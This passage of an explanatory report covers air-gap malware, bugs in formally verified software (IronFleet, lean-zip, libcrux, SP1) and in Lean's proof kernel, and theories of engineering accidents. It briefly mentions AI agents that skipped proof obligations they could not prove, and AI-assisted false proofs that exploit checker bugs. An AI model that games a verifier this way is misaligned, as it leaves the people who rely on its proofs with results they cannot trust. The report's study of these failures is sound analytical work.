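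This may explain why spies seem to have had little use for such methods. An attacker must first get malware onto the isolated computer, and the known way is by USB drive. If staff also carry drives out, the attacker can get the stolen data back the same way, without a receiver near the building. A signal through the air would be more useful at a site where drives go in but never come out.

ESET found that by 2021 such methods had allegedly been used in real attacks, but no case had been publicly disclosed, analyzed and peer-reviewed. It therefore advises defenders to address the methods attackers are known to use before the theoretical ones. The Japanese infection and the tools in Ruby Jumper also relied on removable drives.

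That is sensible advice for most organizations, but the public record can't rule out that someone uses the stranger methods. A radio signal might leave fewer traces than an infected drive, and the organizations most likely to be targets have reasons to keep attacks secret. Governments have long taken the possibility seriously enough to set standards, known as TEMPEST, that limit emissions from sensitive equipment.

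### What an air gap still achieves

Air gaps do seem to limit who can attack. ESET attributed all 17 frameworks to advanced persistent threats, which are skilled groups, usually backed by a government, that pursue chosen targets over long periods. SecurityWeek notes in its report on the study that nation states have the resources such attacks require. Less skilled attackers would probably have made more mistakes and been easier to catch, so their absence from the list is fairly good evidence that air gaps deter them.

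ESET counted only malware that could send data back across the gap, so the list excludes ordinary viruses that arrived on a drive by accident. Such an infection can still disrupt an isolated network, even if nobody outside learns of it.

An air gap also restricts attackers who get in. About half of the frameworks could only send data out. Their developers had to decide beforehand which files to steal and could not correct a mistake or respond to what they found. Most of the others accepted only a small set of commands, which someone had to carry across on a drive. If this happened once a week, an attacker might wait a week or more for each reply, while an intruder on a connected network can get one within seconds.

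Isolation also creates problems for the defenders. Updates arrive late, so the computers behind the gap may be easier to attack once malware has crossed it. These computers also send no warnings to security companies and, as Operation Highland showed, are harder to clean up. The air gap can therefore weaken the other safeguards, which means they are not independent of it.

Some of the risk from USB drives is avoidable. ESET calls removing or disabling every USB port the "ultimate protection", but acknowledges that not every organization could accept this. Otherwise, it recommends leaving ports only on the computers that need them, cleaning each drive before use, and preventing programs from running directly from a drive. Removing a port protects a computer even when staff are careless or in a hurry, as they may be during earthquake relief. Cleaning drives works only if staff do it every time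 and the software recognizes the malware.

Alexis Dorais-Joncas, who led the ESET study, said that a full air gap gives extra protection but is "not a silver bullet". On this view, an air gap makes attacks take more time and skill, and its value depends on how much of each the attackers have.

Muncaster argues that AI is making both cheaper, and that more attackers may soon be able to do what only governments could before. If so, an air gap would keep out fewer of them, even if the network stayed the same. Operation Highland is not evidence of this, because the intruders were inside by 2016, long before AI could have helped them much.

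## Formally verified software and the tools that check it, 2017–2026

An air gap keeps attackers away from software mistakes they could exploit, while formal verification is an attempt to remove those mistakes. Between 2017 and 2026, researchers searched several verified programs for bugs and found many. Most were in the unverified code around the verified parts, some were in the specifications, and hardly any were in the code that the proofs covered. In 2026, people also found bugs in the program that checks the proofs.

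### What a machine-checked proof takes on trust

A machine-checked proof establishes that a program meets its specification. Such proofs can run to thousands of lines, too many for a person to read without missing a gap, so much of the confidence in them comes from the computer's check of each step.

The result still depends on a trusted base. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) list its parts as the specification, the verification tools (including the compiler and the scripts that run the checker), and the libraries, operating system and hardware that the program uses. Verified code usually sends messages and saves files through a thin layer of ordinary code, which they call the shim layer, and the proof assumes that this layer behaves in a certain way.

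Within the verification boundary, a bug can survive only if the specification or the tools also contain a mistake that hides it. Two matching mistakes should be rarer than one, but only if they are independent, a condition that also applied to the DC-10's hydraulic systems. If an engineer misreads a standard and then writes both the program and the specification, the proof may succeed even though the program is wrong.

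### Three distributed systems, 2017

Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes of distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. In these systems, several computers keep copies of the same data, which must stay consistent even if messages go missing or a computer crashes. The rules for keeping the copies consistent, called protocols, are hard to program correctly. The researchers read the code, ran tests that imitated faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

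| Location | Bugs | Possible effects |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol code | 0 | None |
| Shim layer | 11 | Servers crash or hang, lose data or return wrong results |
| Specification | 2 | An incorrect program passes verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tools report success without a valid check, or cannot check at all |

The shim layer bugs came from false assumptions about networks, disks and memory. Verdi's server relied on the operating system to deliver each client's request in one piece, and crashed when part of a request arrived before the rest. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated in a way that can drop or repeat messages, so an old update could arrive again and overwrite a newer one. Chapar's developers replied that the consistency guarantee holds if communication has the properties stated in the model. They were right about the theorem,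 but the servers' communication did not have those properties.

One of the eleven lies on the boundary. A function that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code ran out of memory when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof covered the function's return value but not its memory use, much as Bentley's proof of binary search was about integers of unlimited size.

Fonseca and colleagues tested IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the program to disable the part that discards duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers answered that they had known the specification omitted this feature and did not count it as part of the property they had set out to prove. The original program did discard duplicates, but verification would not have caught a later change that broke this feature.

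The bugs in the tools were more alarming. If the prover crashed, the tool that built IronFleet could report that any program had passed, even one that asserted something false. The copy of the prover that came with IronFleet did crash, because someone had packaged it with incompatible libraries. Neither bug was in the code that carries out the proofs. Fonseca and colleagues suggest testing whether the tools reject a program that should fail.

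In more than eight months, with a search aimed specifically at the protocols, the researchers found no protocol bugs in the three verified systems. They also sampled 555 known bugs in four unverified systems and found 12 in the protocols, with at least one in each system. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because only about 2 percent of the sampled bugs were in protocols, and at that rate we would expect none among the 16 bugs found in the verified systems. But most of the sampled bugs were in management tools and data storage, which the verified systems largely lacked. In the parts most like the verified systems (communication, recovery, record-keeping and protocols), 12 of 58 bugs were in protocols. If the verified systems had the same mix, the chance that none of their 11 server bugs would be in a protocol is (46/58)¹¹, or about 8 percent. The long search is better evidence than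 either calculation that verification kept bugs out of the protocols.

The unverified systems were also larger and had many more users, so Fonseca and colleagues do not compare total bug counts. They note that the faulty interfaces were typically only a few hundred lines long, a tiny part of the trusted base. The tests they built for these interfaces detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

### lean-zip

Ten AI agents used Lean, which is both a programming language and a system for writing and checking proofs, to produce lean-zip, a verified program for compressing files. One of its main theorems is, in plain words:

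> For any data smaller than 1 gigabyte, compressing the data and then decompressing the result gives back the original.

This theorem covers only files that lean-zip itself has compressed. It doesn't cover what happens when an attacker supplies a file that no compressor produced. A program that left every file unchanged during both compression and decompression would also satisfy the theorem, so the project's other proofs, which cover the standard compression method and a checksum, matter too.

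kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend's attempt to break the program. The tester gave the code to an AI agent, Claude, after removing the theorems and documentation, so that the agent would not give up on learning that the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that try huge numbers of altered inputs, for about 19 hours.

In 105,823,818 runs, the tests found no memory fault in the application code, but they found two bugs elsewhere. The part that reads the list of files in an archive used a size stated in the archive without checking it, so it could run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about that part. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every running Lean program depends on, where a calculation of how much memory to set aside could overflow. This bug affected every version of Lean 4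 up to April 2026, and a repair was pending when the post appeared.

The absence of memory faults is impressive, since ordinary compression software has had such faults for decades. It is less clear how much the theorems contributed. The fuzzing tested mainly for crashes and memory errors, and Lean's type system already prevents many of those in unverified programs. Measuring what the proofs added would require running the same tests on a Lean program without proofs.

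The post compares the result with a 2011 study of compilers. According to Fonseca and colleagues, that study found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 in CompCert, a verified compiler. The post adds that none of those 11 were in CompCert's verified optimization steps.

### Thirteen flaws in libcrux and hpke-rs

Cryspen, a company that sells verified software, advertised its cryptographic library libcrux as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance". In November 2025 a user reported that libcrux could produce different keys from the same starting data on different computers. The fault was in unverified code used in place of an instruction that some processors lack.

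Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who runs the company Symbolic Software, then looked for more vulnerabilities. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) counts thirteen, including the one from November. Nine were in unverified code. One of these confused the order of bytes and caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) describes several of the nine in detail. The encryption in hpke-rs is secure only if no message number repeats, but its message counter returned to zero after about 4.3 billion, as the Therac-25's counter did after 255. In another case, a verified routine correctly reported that a message had failed to decrypt, but the unverified code that called it crashed the program. The file already contained code to handle the failure correctly, but someone had disabled it.

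The other four were in the specifications and proofs. The clearest is an arithmetic mistake in Cryspen's specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that should resist quantum computers. One step of the standard multiplies a number *y* by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. If *d* is 4 and *y* is 1, the result is 3,329/16, which rounds to 208. A program can round by adding half the divisor, here 8, before dividing and discarding the remainder. Cryspen's specification added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 and is right for the reverse operation, so it required a result of 312.

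A second mistake in the ML-KEM specification was a missing conversion between two representations of the same data. The third mistake was a false statement, in a proof, that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in a single bit. The fourth was in the proofs for ML-DSA, a digital signature method. The proofs defined multiplication as squaring the first number and ignoring the second.

According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), the running program did both ML-KEM calculations correctly. A complete check should have exposed the mismatch between the correct program and the incorrect specification, but the check was incomplete. F*, the language of the proofs, lets developers "admit" a module, which makes the checker accept its claims without proof. Philipp's AI agents used a similar device to remove obligations they could not prove. Cryspen's build settings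 admitted slow modules by default. One of these modules, which Cryspen's documentation listed as fully verified, contained the false 12-bit statement. Symbolic Software found no script or automatic test in the repository that turned on the full check.

The multiplication mistake was harder to detect. The faulty definition was hidden from the prover, which relied on a list of facts about multiplication that the developers had stated without proof. Those facts were true of real multiplication but contradicted the definition, and a contradiction can make anything provable. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) concludes that "verified" is an empty word when the axioms are false. This seems too strong, because if the proofs used only the listed facts, they would still work with a corrected definition. The running code used the processor's own multiplication, so the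 mistake did not affect it.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, had replied to the first findings in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), writing that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software published the first three of the four mistakes in specifications and proofs later that day, and the fourth afterwards. His statement is still defensible if "verified code" means only the program that runs, since none of the four is known to have made it compute a wrong answer. But a customer who reads that a library is verified probably assumes that the specification is right and that someone has run the proofs.

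Bhargavan also wrote that Cryspen runs its proofs automatically and must reverify all the code for every change. This is hard to reconcile with the build settings, though an automatic run would still have reported success, because an admitted module cannot fail verification.

Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, sells audits and has released a competitor to hpke-rs. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen blocked the firm's account and closed the fixes the firm had submitted, but later adopted them. The technical claims are easy to check because the code is public and anyone can redo the arithmetic. In March 2026 Cryspen fixed two more bugs reported by Symbolic Software, both in the unverified code that checks ML-DSA signatures, and credited the discoverer. Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", as quoted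 in flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*.

Other evidence suggests that the core of libcrux works. According to *cross checking post quantum kem part 2* (2026), about 10 million tests comparing its ML-KEM code with other implementations found no differences in the results. Bhargavan also cites HACL*, an older verified library that he helped build and that Firefox and Linux use. He writes that in nine years its developers had to correct a specification twice, while users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C code that accompany its 245,000 lines of verified source code. He is not neutral, but Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in systems they had not helped build.

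Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic code. He writes that the two projects differ significantly in how they document what their proofs cover and in whether they run the proofs automatically.

### SP1 Hypercube

SP1 Hypercube, made by Succinct Labs, runs a program and produces a short certificate that the program ran correctly. Anyone can check the certificate without running the program again, which is why developers of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum are interested in such systems. In October 2025 Succinct announced that it and the security company Nethermind had used Lean to verify "the entire core" of SP1. The verification it described covered 62 instructions of RISC-V, the public processor standard that SP1 follows.

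SP1 represents each step of a run as a row of numbers that must satisfy certain equations. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, published by the Ethereum Foundation, explains the theorem for each instruction. In plain words:

> If a row satisfies SP1's equations for an instruction, and the row's numbers match the machine's state before the step, then SP1 and the RISC-V standard give the same state after the step.

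This property, soundness, means that SP1 accepts no incorrect step. Each theorem covers a single step. The correctness of a whole run also depends on SP1 joining the steps properly and keeping its memory consistent, both of which Succinct's announcement listed as assumptions.

SP1 had a bug that prevented it from certifying some correct steps, which soundness does not rule out. The JALR instruction adds two numbers to get the address it jumps to. The standard requires it to then set the last binary digit of the sum to zero, so that 1,001 becomes 1,000. SP1 left this out and rejected any sum that was not a multiple of four. If a valid program depended on the missing step, the software that produces certificates crashed. An attacker might have used this to interrupt a service, but not to obtain a certificate for a false result.

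The theorem for JALR assumed that the sum, before any correction, was a multiple of four, which excluded every case in which the bug appears. According to a comment in the code, the assumption still needed a proof. But even a finished proof of soundness would not have revealed the bug. Soundness requires only that every step a system accepts is correct, so a system that rejected every program would be sound, and SP1 rejected all the affected jumps.

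Ordinary testing found the bug. SP1 passed 62 of the 64 official RISC-V tests that Gunton describes, failing the one for JALR and one for an instruction it had never implemented. Compilers almost never produce the affected jumps, so few users would have noticed the bug. Succinct fixed it in its next release.

After this discovery, Alex Hicks had an AI agent list every theorem with its assumptions and judge whether they were reasonable. Because of a copying error, the theorem for one comparison instruction contained two contradictory assumptions. One required a number in the row to be 0, and the other required the same number to be 1. No row satisfies both, so the theorem was true but proved nothing about the instruction. For four instructions that load two or four bytes from memory, the specification described loading a single byte. Other instructions had unfinished proofs or no theorem.

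Gunton's final count is 51 complete and correct theorems for the 62 instructions. Of these, 40 are for the 41 arithmetic and logical instructions, which Nethermind worked on, and 11 are for the other 21, which Succinct handled. Nethermind may have done better because outside specialists are more careful, but arithmetic is probably also easier to specify than memory.

A missing theorem does not mean the instruction is faulty. SP1 had executed the comparison instruction correctly all along, and the proof was easy once someone removed the extra assumption. Gunton credits Succinct with stating many of its assumptions openly, but writes that the announcement contained "significant misleading statements". Readers of the announcement could not have known that 11 of the 62 theorems were missing, unfinished or wrong. A proof checker can list unfinished proofs on request, but it can't detect that a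 specification describes the wrong instruction.

### Flaws in the checker

The proofs for SP1 and lean-zip rely on Lean's kernel, a small program that makes the final check on whether a proof is valid. People, AI systems and the rest of Lean can produce a proof by any method, and the kernel should reject it if a step is wrong. This concentrates trust in a small amount of code, so a mistake there is serious. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts one contradiction will accept a proof of any statement.

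Programmers have therefore written other kernels, such as Nanoda, in a different programming language. In June 2026, Lean (2026) recommended comparing the kernels' results, since a disagreement can expose a bug that neither kernel would reveal alone. The next month, two of the kernels accepted a false proof.

On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of Nanoda.

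The proof was invalid because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it to Lean's developers, who pushed a fix within an hour. Lean's release notes (2026) list a corrected version dated the same day. The kernel had failed to check one part of certain definitions, according to the developers' account, which skybrian excerpted at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's normal input process does check that part, so only someone who sent a definition directly to the kernel could trigger the bug. The developers describe it as a mistake in the program, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory.

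Nanoda did not have this bug, but it had a different one, which another person had reported and its developer had fixed the week before. The false proof used both bugs. A third checker, which *Lean4Lean* (2026) presents as a way to prove theorems about Lean's own kernel, shared the official kernel's bug because its programmers had copied that part of the design, so it was not an independent check on that part.

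Comparing checkers works better against honest mistakes than against someone who knows of a bug in each checker and writes a proof that exploits both. Similarly, error-correcting memory protects well against random errors but less well against Rowhammer. Lean's developers conclude that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two separate bugs, but that users have to keep both checkers up to date.

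Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about Nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair, suggested that AI models had become good enough to find such bugs. Other discoveries support him. According to Lean (2026), on July 22 the developers had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Lean (2026) announced repairs for three more routes to a false proof, all found by OpenAI's internal models. Nanoda, too, had accepted one of those proofs. After the Collatz case, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, said that "this is going to keep happening" (quoted in Brossard, 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*).

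The security company Trail of Bits found a different kind of problem in Lean while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean can evaluate an expression from its logical definition or, faster, by running compiled code. For one function that handles text, the two methods could give different answers, and a proof that used both could reach a contradiction. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses this contradiction in a few lines that Lean accepted as a correct proof of the theorem, which mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove.

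The flaw was outside Lean's kernel. A proof that uses compiled code also relies on the compiler being correct, and Lean records this as an extra axiom. Anyone who listed the theorem's axioms in Lean would have seen it. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory fault about three hours after the report and removed the disagreement within five days.

Neither the Collatz case nor Trail of Bits' finding shows that any genuine published proof is wrong. Both false proofs used constructions designed to exploit a bug, which an honest author would be unlikely to write by accident. The bugs matter more to people who accept proofs from strangers, or from AI systems for which exploiting the checker may be easier than proving the theorem.

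A user worried about an older proof can rerun it through a repaired checker, as Brossard advises for security-critical work. This is far cheaper than repairing a fleet of airplanes or replacing memory chips. Lean's developers also keep a public collection of tests for proof checkers, which now includes the Collatz flaw. According to Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, current versions of both the official kernel and Nanoda reject it.

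## How the failures resemble each other, and how they differ

The arguments for relying on systems as different as a proof checker and an airliner went wrong in similar ways. The table compares the cases. Rowhammer and Spectre have separate rows because they broke different premises. Lean's kernel has its own row because a mistake in a checker can undermine proofs about any program.

| Case | Claim | False premise | What survived | What limited the harm |
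|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | The machine cannot overdose a patient | The software has no dangerous errors | At most, the estimates of hardware faults | Little, until AECL added hardware safeguards |
| Flight 232 | Losing all three hydraulic systems is too remote to plan for | The systems fail independently | Protection against losing one or two systems | Thrust from the wing engines, and the crew's skill |
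| Java | A program that passes the type checks cannot misuse data | A class's name identifies it; memory works; any type with a value meets its constraints | The proofs, for the simplified languages they described | Run-time checks and restrictions on applets |
| Rowhammer | A program can change only its own data | Memory changes only when a program writes to it | The checks on ordinary reads and writes | Defenses that make attacks harder |
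| Spectre | A program learns nothing from an access that a check blocks | A blocked access leaves no trace | Protection against changes to data | Separate processes for different websites |
| Air gaps | A remote attack cannot reach the computer | Data has no other way in | The theorem about networks with no connecting path | Attackers' slow, limited contact with their malware |
| Verified software | The program is correct | The specification, tools and surrounding code are right | Nearly all the code that the proofs covered | Tests and outside reviewers |
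| Lean's kernel | Any proof the kernel accepts is valid | The kernel has no mistakes | Lean's underlying theory | Fast repairs, and the option of rechecking old proofs |

### Recurring patterns

Often the model left out a layer of the real system. Java's soundness proofs omitted memory errors and, later, null. The argument for browser sandboxes omitted the cache, and a network diagram omits the people who carry USB drives between rooms. Rereading a proof won't expose a gap like this, because every step may be correct.

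Other faults were at the verification boundary, including most of the bugs in the three distributed systems and in Cryspen's libraries. A system can fail there even if the parts on both sides work as intended. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded during the descent. The software interpreted the signal as a landing, as its engineers had designed it to, and shut down the engines too early. Engineers could have proved that the software met its requirements, and the spacecraft would still have crashed.

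Analysts have also left out part of the problem on purpose. AECL's fault tree left out software errors, General Electric's calculation assumed a fan disk without flaws, and the theorem for one SP1 instruction excluded by assumption every case in which the bug appeared. These exclusions are easier to find than oversights because someone has usually written them down. Leveson and Turner observe that safety analyses tend to omit factors that are hard to quantify, even though these may matter more than the ones they include. The resulting numbers can look precise because the most uncertain part is missing.

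The DC-10's hydraulic systems are the clearest case of safeguards that engineers wrongly counted as independent, but there are many others. *When Failure is an Option* (2009), by John Downer, who studies the sociology of technology, describes several. When the Ariane 5 rocket first flew in 1996, its guidance computer and an identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other because their software had produced a number too large for it to handle. In another case, all three engines of a Lockheed L-1011 leaked oil because the same maintenance staff had left the seals out of each one.

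An extra safeguard can also cause the accident it should prevent. Downer imagines an airplane that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the airplane. Each engine therefore has a 0.99 chance of not exploding and a 0.09 chance of failing without an explosion. With *n* engines, the probability of a safe flight is

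> 0.99ⁿ − 0.09ⁿ,

which is the chance that no engine explodes, minus the chance that all of them fail quietly. The airplane is lost on 2.8 percent of flights with two engines and 3.9 percent with four. The numbers are deliberately unrealistic, but Boeing argued, with very different ones, that its 777 was safer with two engines. Something similar happened at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966. According to Dulac and colleagues, a piece of zirconium installed as an additional safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

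Sometimes the safeguard has an exception because people could not get their work done without one. Staff carry USB drives across air gaps, phones with little memory run Chrome without Site Isolation, and Cryspen's default settings skipped the proofs that took longest to check. The Therac-25 also had such an exception. It compared the settings an operator made by hand in the treatment room with the values typed at the console. *Medical Devices* reports that operators complained about the time this took, so AECL let them copy the values by pressing the return key. A copied value matches the original, so the comparison could no longer catch a wrong setting. The quick series of key presses also contributed to several of the accidents. An auditor might not learn of such exceptions from the original design, but the people who use the system every day probably know about them.

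Claims also lose their conditions when people repeat them. Succinct's announcement that it had verified "the entire core" of SP1 didn't tell readers which theorems were missing or unfinished. AECL cited a calculation that switch failures would be rarer as evidence that its machine could not have burned a patient. A finding from sociology, which Downer cites in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), may help explain this: outsiders tend to trust a technical result more than the engineers who produced it, because they have not seen the uncertainty in the work. The developers of seL4 fit this pattern, since they publish a list of their own assumptions. AECL's engineers seem not to, since they were as confident as anyone. But a single programmer had written the Therac-25's software, so the engineers who answered the hospitals may have been outsiders to it themselves.

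### Lost preparation and slow diagnosis

In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost power in all four engines. According to Downer, the aviation industry had considered losing all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. Pilots who followed this training would have doubted accurate readings. The engines restarted after the airplane descended out of the ash, and it landed safely in Jakarta.

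Confidence can also lead people to skip cheap precautions. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan stood on a 13-foot cliff because its designers expected waves of at most 10.5 feet. In March 2011 a wave of perhaps 30 to 46 feet hit it. The sociologist Charles Perrow, writing three weeks later in *Fukushima, risk, and probability* (2011), noted that the emergency generators were reportedly in a basement that could flood, and that protecting them would have been inexpensive. A former director of the plant said that while he ran it, "the thought of a tsunami never crossed my mind". Japan's nuclear regulators had considered a tsunami, but concluded that the sealed containment structure would prevent any damage to the nuclear part of a plant.

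Investigators who have ruled out the true cause of an accident will look for another one. At Yakima the staff examined a heating pad, and at Tyler AECL's engineers suggested an electric shock. Evidence against one wrong explanation only led people to the next. Leveson and Turner point out that investigators can always blame a software error on a brief hardware fault unless the machine records its internal state. AECL could therefore keep blaming a switch at Hamilton even though its engineers found nothing wrong with it.

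Lean's developers had never assumed that their kernel was free of mistakes, and they repaired it within an hour of the report about the false Collatz proof. Their attitude only partly explains the quick repair, because a short program that fails every time is much easier to diagnose than a radiation machine that fails once in hundreds of treatments. The harm from being unprepared also varies. The NTSB's simulator tests suggest that even a trained crew could not have landed Flight 232 safely.

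### Where the cases differ

Nobody was trying to make the Therac-25 or the DC-10 fail. An accident that requires two unlikely events is rare, but an attacker can cause both deliberately. The false Collatz proof, for example, relied on bugs in two of Lean's kernels. Failure rates from ordinary use are therefore weak evidence of how a system will hold up under attack.

In most of the computing cases the central theorem was true, but one of its premises was false of the real system. In others the reasoning itself was unreliable, as with Lean's kernel or the contradictory facts in libcrux's proofs. A false premise can be worse than a broken argument. Spectre left the theorems about type safety intact, yet it has taken far longer to repair than Lean's kernel. The distinction is more useful for deciding what to recheck. If a premise fails on one kind of machine, the guarantee still holds on others,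 but a faulty checker puts every proof that relied on it in doubt.

The harm seems to have depended more on whether there was a second safeguard. The same software error blew fuses on the Therac-20 and killed patients on the Therac-25, and Java's run-time checks stopped Amin and Tate's program. The eight cases in the table are too few to establish a general rule.

A second safeguard can also make people careless about the first. Dulac and colleagues write that managers decided to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather in 1986 partly because its booster rockets had two O-rings, or rubber seals. The managers thought the shuttle would survive if the main seal failed, but its failure made the backup fail too.

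### Selection and hindsight

We can't estimate from these cases how often impossibility claims fail, because this report includes only claims that failed. The table would look the same whether the six cases or families came from a pool of ten claims, a failure rate of 60 percent, or from a pool of 10,000, a rate of 0.06 percent. To estimate the rate, someone would need a list of claims drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out.

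Successes attract much less attention than failures. Engineers put the odds of losing the DC-10's hydraulics at one in a billion, a figure that looks absurd after Flight 232. But Downer writes in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that the accident record of modern jetliners implies that their critical systems run for more than a billion hours between failures. So some very confident claims about airplanes have turned out to be roughly right. He argues that this is due to manufacturers studying their failures for decades and changing their designs slowly, so that the lessons still applied, more than to calculation.

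Researchers who choose successful cases to study can make the opposite mistake. In the 1980s and 1990s, some sociologists studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other "high reliability organizations" to learn how hazardous work can be done safely. Dulac and colleagues object that these systems had slack built into them. Controllers keep airplanes far apart, and a carrier in peacetime can delay landings in bad weather. We may therefore learn little from their good records about systems without such slack. One researcher also defined high reliability loosely, counting any organization that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Dulac and colleagues reply that for most dangerous activities, one can imagine a failure every second, so almost any organization would qualify.

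The six patterns described above have a similar weakness, because they are so loose that it would be hard to find a failure that fits none of them. They also overlap. A USB drive is both a layer missing from the network diagram and an exception that daily work requires, and null could count as a missing layer or an excluded component.

A pattern is more convincing if someone describes it before later cases occur. Fonseca and colleagues described faults at the verification boundary in 2017, and most of the bugs later found in Cryspen's libraries and lean-zip were also in unverified code. This is some evidence that the pattern is real. However, people may have looked hardest where they expected to find bugs, and SP1's problems were mainly in its theorems. A better test would be to give analysts old designs whose histories they did not know, ask them to mark the patterns, and check whether the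 marked designs had failed more often.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen the failures

Sociologists and engineers classify accidents in several ways, and they disagree most about foresight. In the 1970s the sociologist Barry Turner described disasters as "failures of foresight", in which people overlooked warnings that could have prevented the disaster.

Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents have no such warnings. They occur in systems with many hidden interactions and little slack, where small faults combine in ways that nobody could have predicted. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which involved a blocked filter, closed valves, and a tag that hid a warning light, all unremarkable by themselves. Perrow concluded that if such a system could cause a catastrophe, it might be better not to build it.

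Downer adds another kind of unforeseeable accident, caused by a false belief that engineers had good reasons to hold. He calls it "epistemic" and, in later work, "rational". In April 1988 an 18-foot section of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, killing a flight attendant. Boeing had divided the skin into small panels with straps between them, so that a tear would open one panel and go no further. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches, and engineers believed that inspectors would find any crack before it grew that long. Boeing had also pressurized and depressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times without producing a major crack. But that fuselage was new, properly bonded and dry, while the Aloha airplane was 19 years old and badly bonded, and had spent years in salty air. Tiny cracks along a row of its rivets suddenly joined into one that was too long for the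 straps to stop.

Downer's general argument doesn't depend on this example. Tests always simplify the world, so even a well-tested belief may be false, and some accidents will result from false beliefs that nobody had reason to doubt. This is a convincing argument that such accidents exist, but it doesn't show how common they are or how to recognize one. The NTSB blamed Aloha's maintenance program, and manufacturers could use Downer's label to excuse carelessness. He acknowledges this problem and offers no simple rule for deciding who is to blame.

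Perrow's category of normal accidents is also hard to apply. Hopkins objects in *The limits of normal accident theory* that it covers very few accidents and that its concepts are poorly defined. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, Hopkins (2001) questions whether even Perrow's main example belongs in it. Perrow counted the DC-10's cargo door failures as normal accidents, but Downer thinks they were epistemic, because a single part had failed. Perrow (2011) presented Fukushima as an example of the disasters that normal accidents produce, but in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) he wrote that it was not a normal accident, because the plant's owner had admitted ignoring warnings. He had already blamed ignored warnings in 2011, so he may have changed his classification of the accident more than his explanation of it.

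Dulac and colleagues consider Perrow too pessimistic. They agree that nobody can predict every way a complex system might fail, but argue that engineers can still prevent whole classes of accidents. A shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing why a ship might sink. In their view, Perrow thinks of safety mainly as adding backups, which do make a system more complicated. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design or separate its parts.

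The Therac-25 and the DC-10 suggest that engineers can guard against a hazard without foreseeing its cause. It would have been hard to guess that quickly correcting a typing mistake on the Therac-25 could cause an overdose, but the earlier Therac-20's circuits guarded against overdoses whatever their cause. Similarly, protecting the DC-10's hydraulics from a burst engine did not require foreseeing the flaw in one titanium disk, and the FAA had asked Douglas to consider such a burst in 1970.

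Downer would reply that warnings look clearer afterwards than they did at the time. One clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, according to *Medical Devices*, so another error message would not have stood out. This is a fair point about Malfunction 54, but it is less persuasive about the question Tim Still says he asked AECL in 1985, which described the hazard almost exactly.

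Spectre is the best candidate for an epistemic accident, since engineers had good reason to believe that a processor's wrong guesses were harmless. As Downer would expect, the same mistake affected many designs and forced engineers to rethink what a correct processor guarantees. None of the cases fits Perrow's description well, because a false premise was a major cause of each failure. But this report only includes cases with a false premise, so this is not evidence against his theory.

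The comparison with lifeboats also has limits. Boeing's straps were meant to contain a tear from any cause, but they failed because their design relied on the same mistaken belief about how cracks grow. Some harms also have no equivalent of a lifeboat. Nobody can take back a password once an attacker has read it, whereas a circuit can shut off a radiation beam after one excessive pulse.

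## How far a proof or design argument should raise confidence

Experts accepted most of the arguments behind the failed claims. People who have to rely on a new claim usually can't check the whole argument for it, so they need a way to allow for the chance that the argument is wrong.

### The risk that an estimate leaves out

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this. Let X be the failure, and let A mean that the argument about it is sound. Then

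> P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

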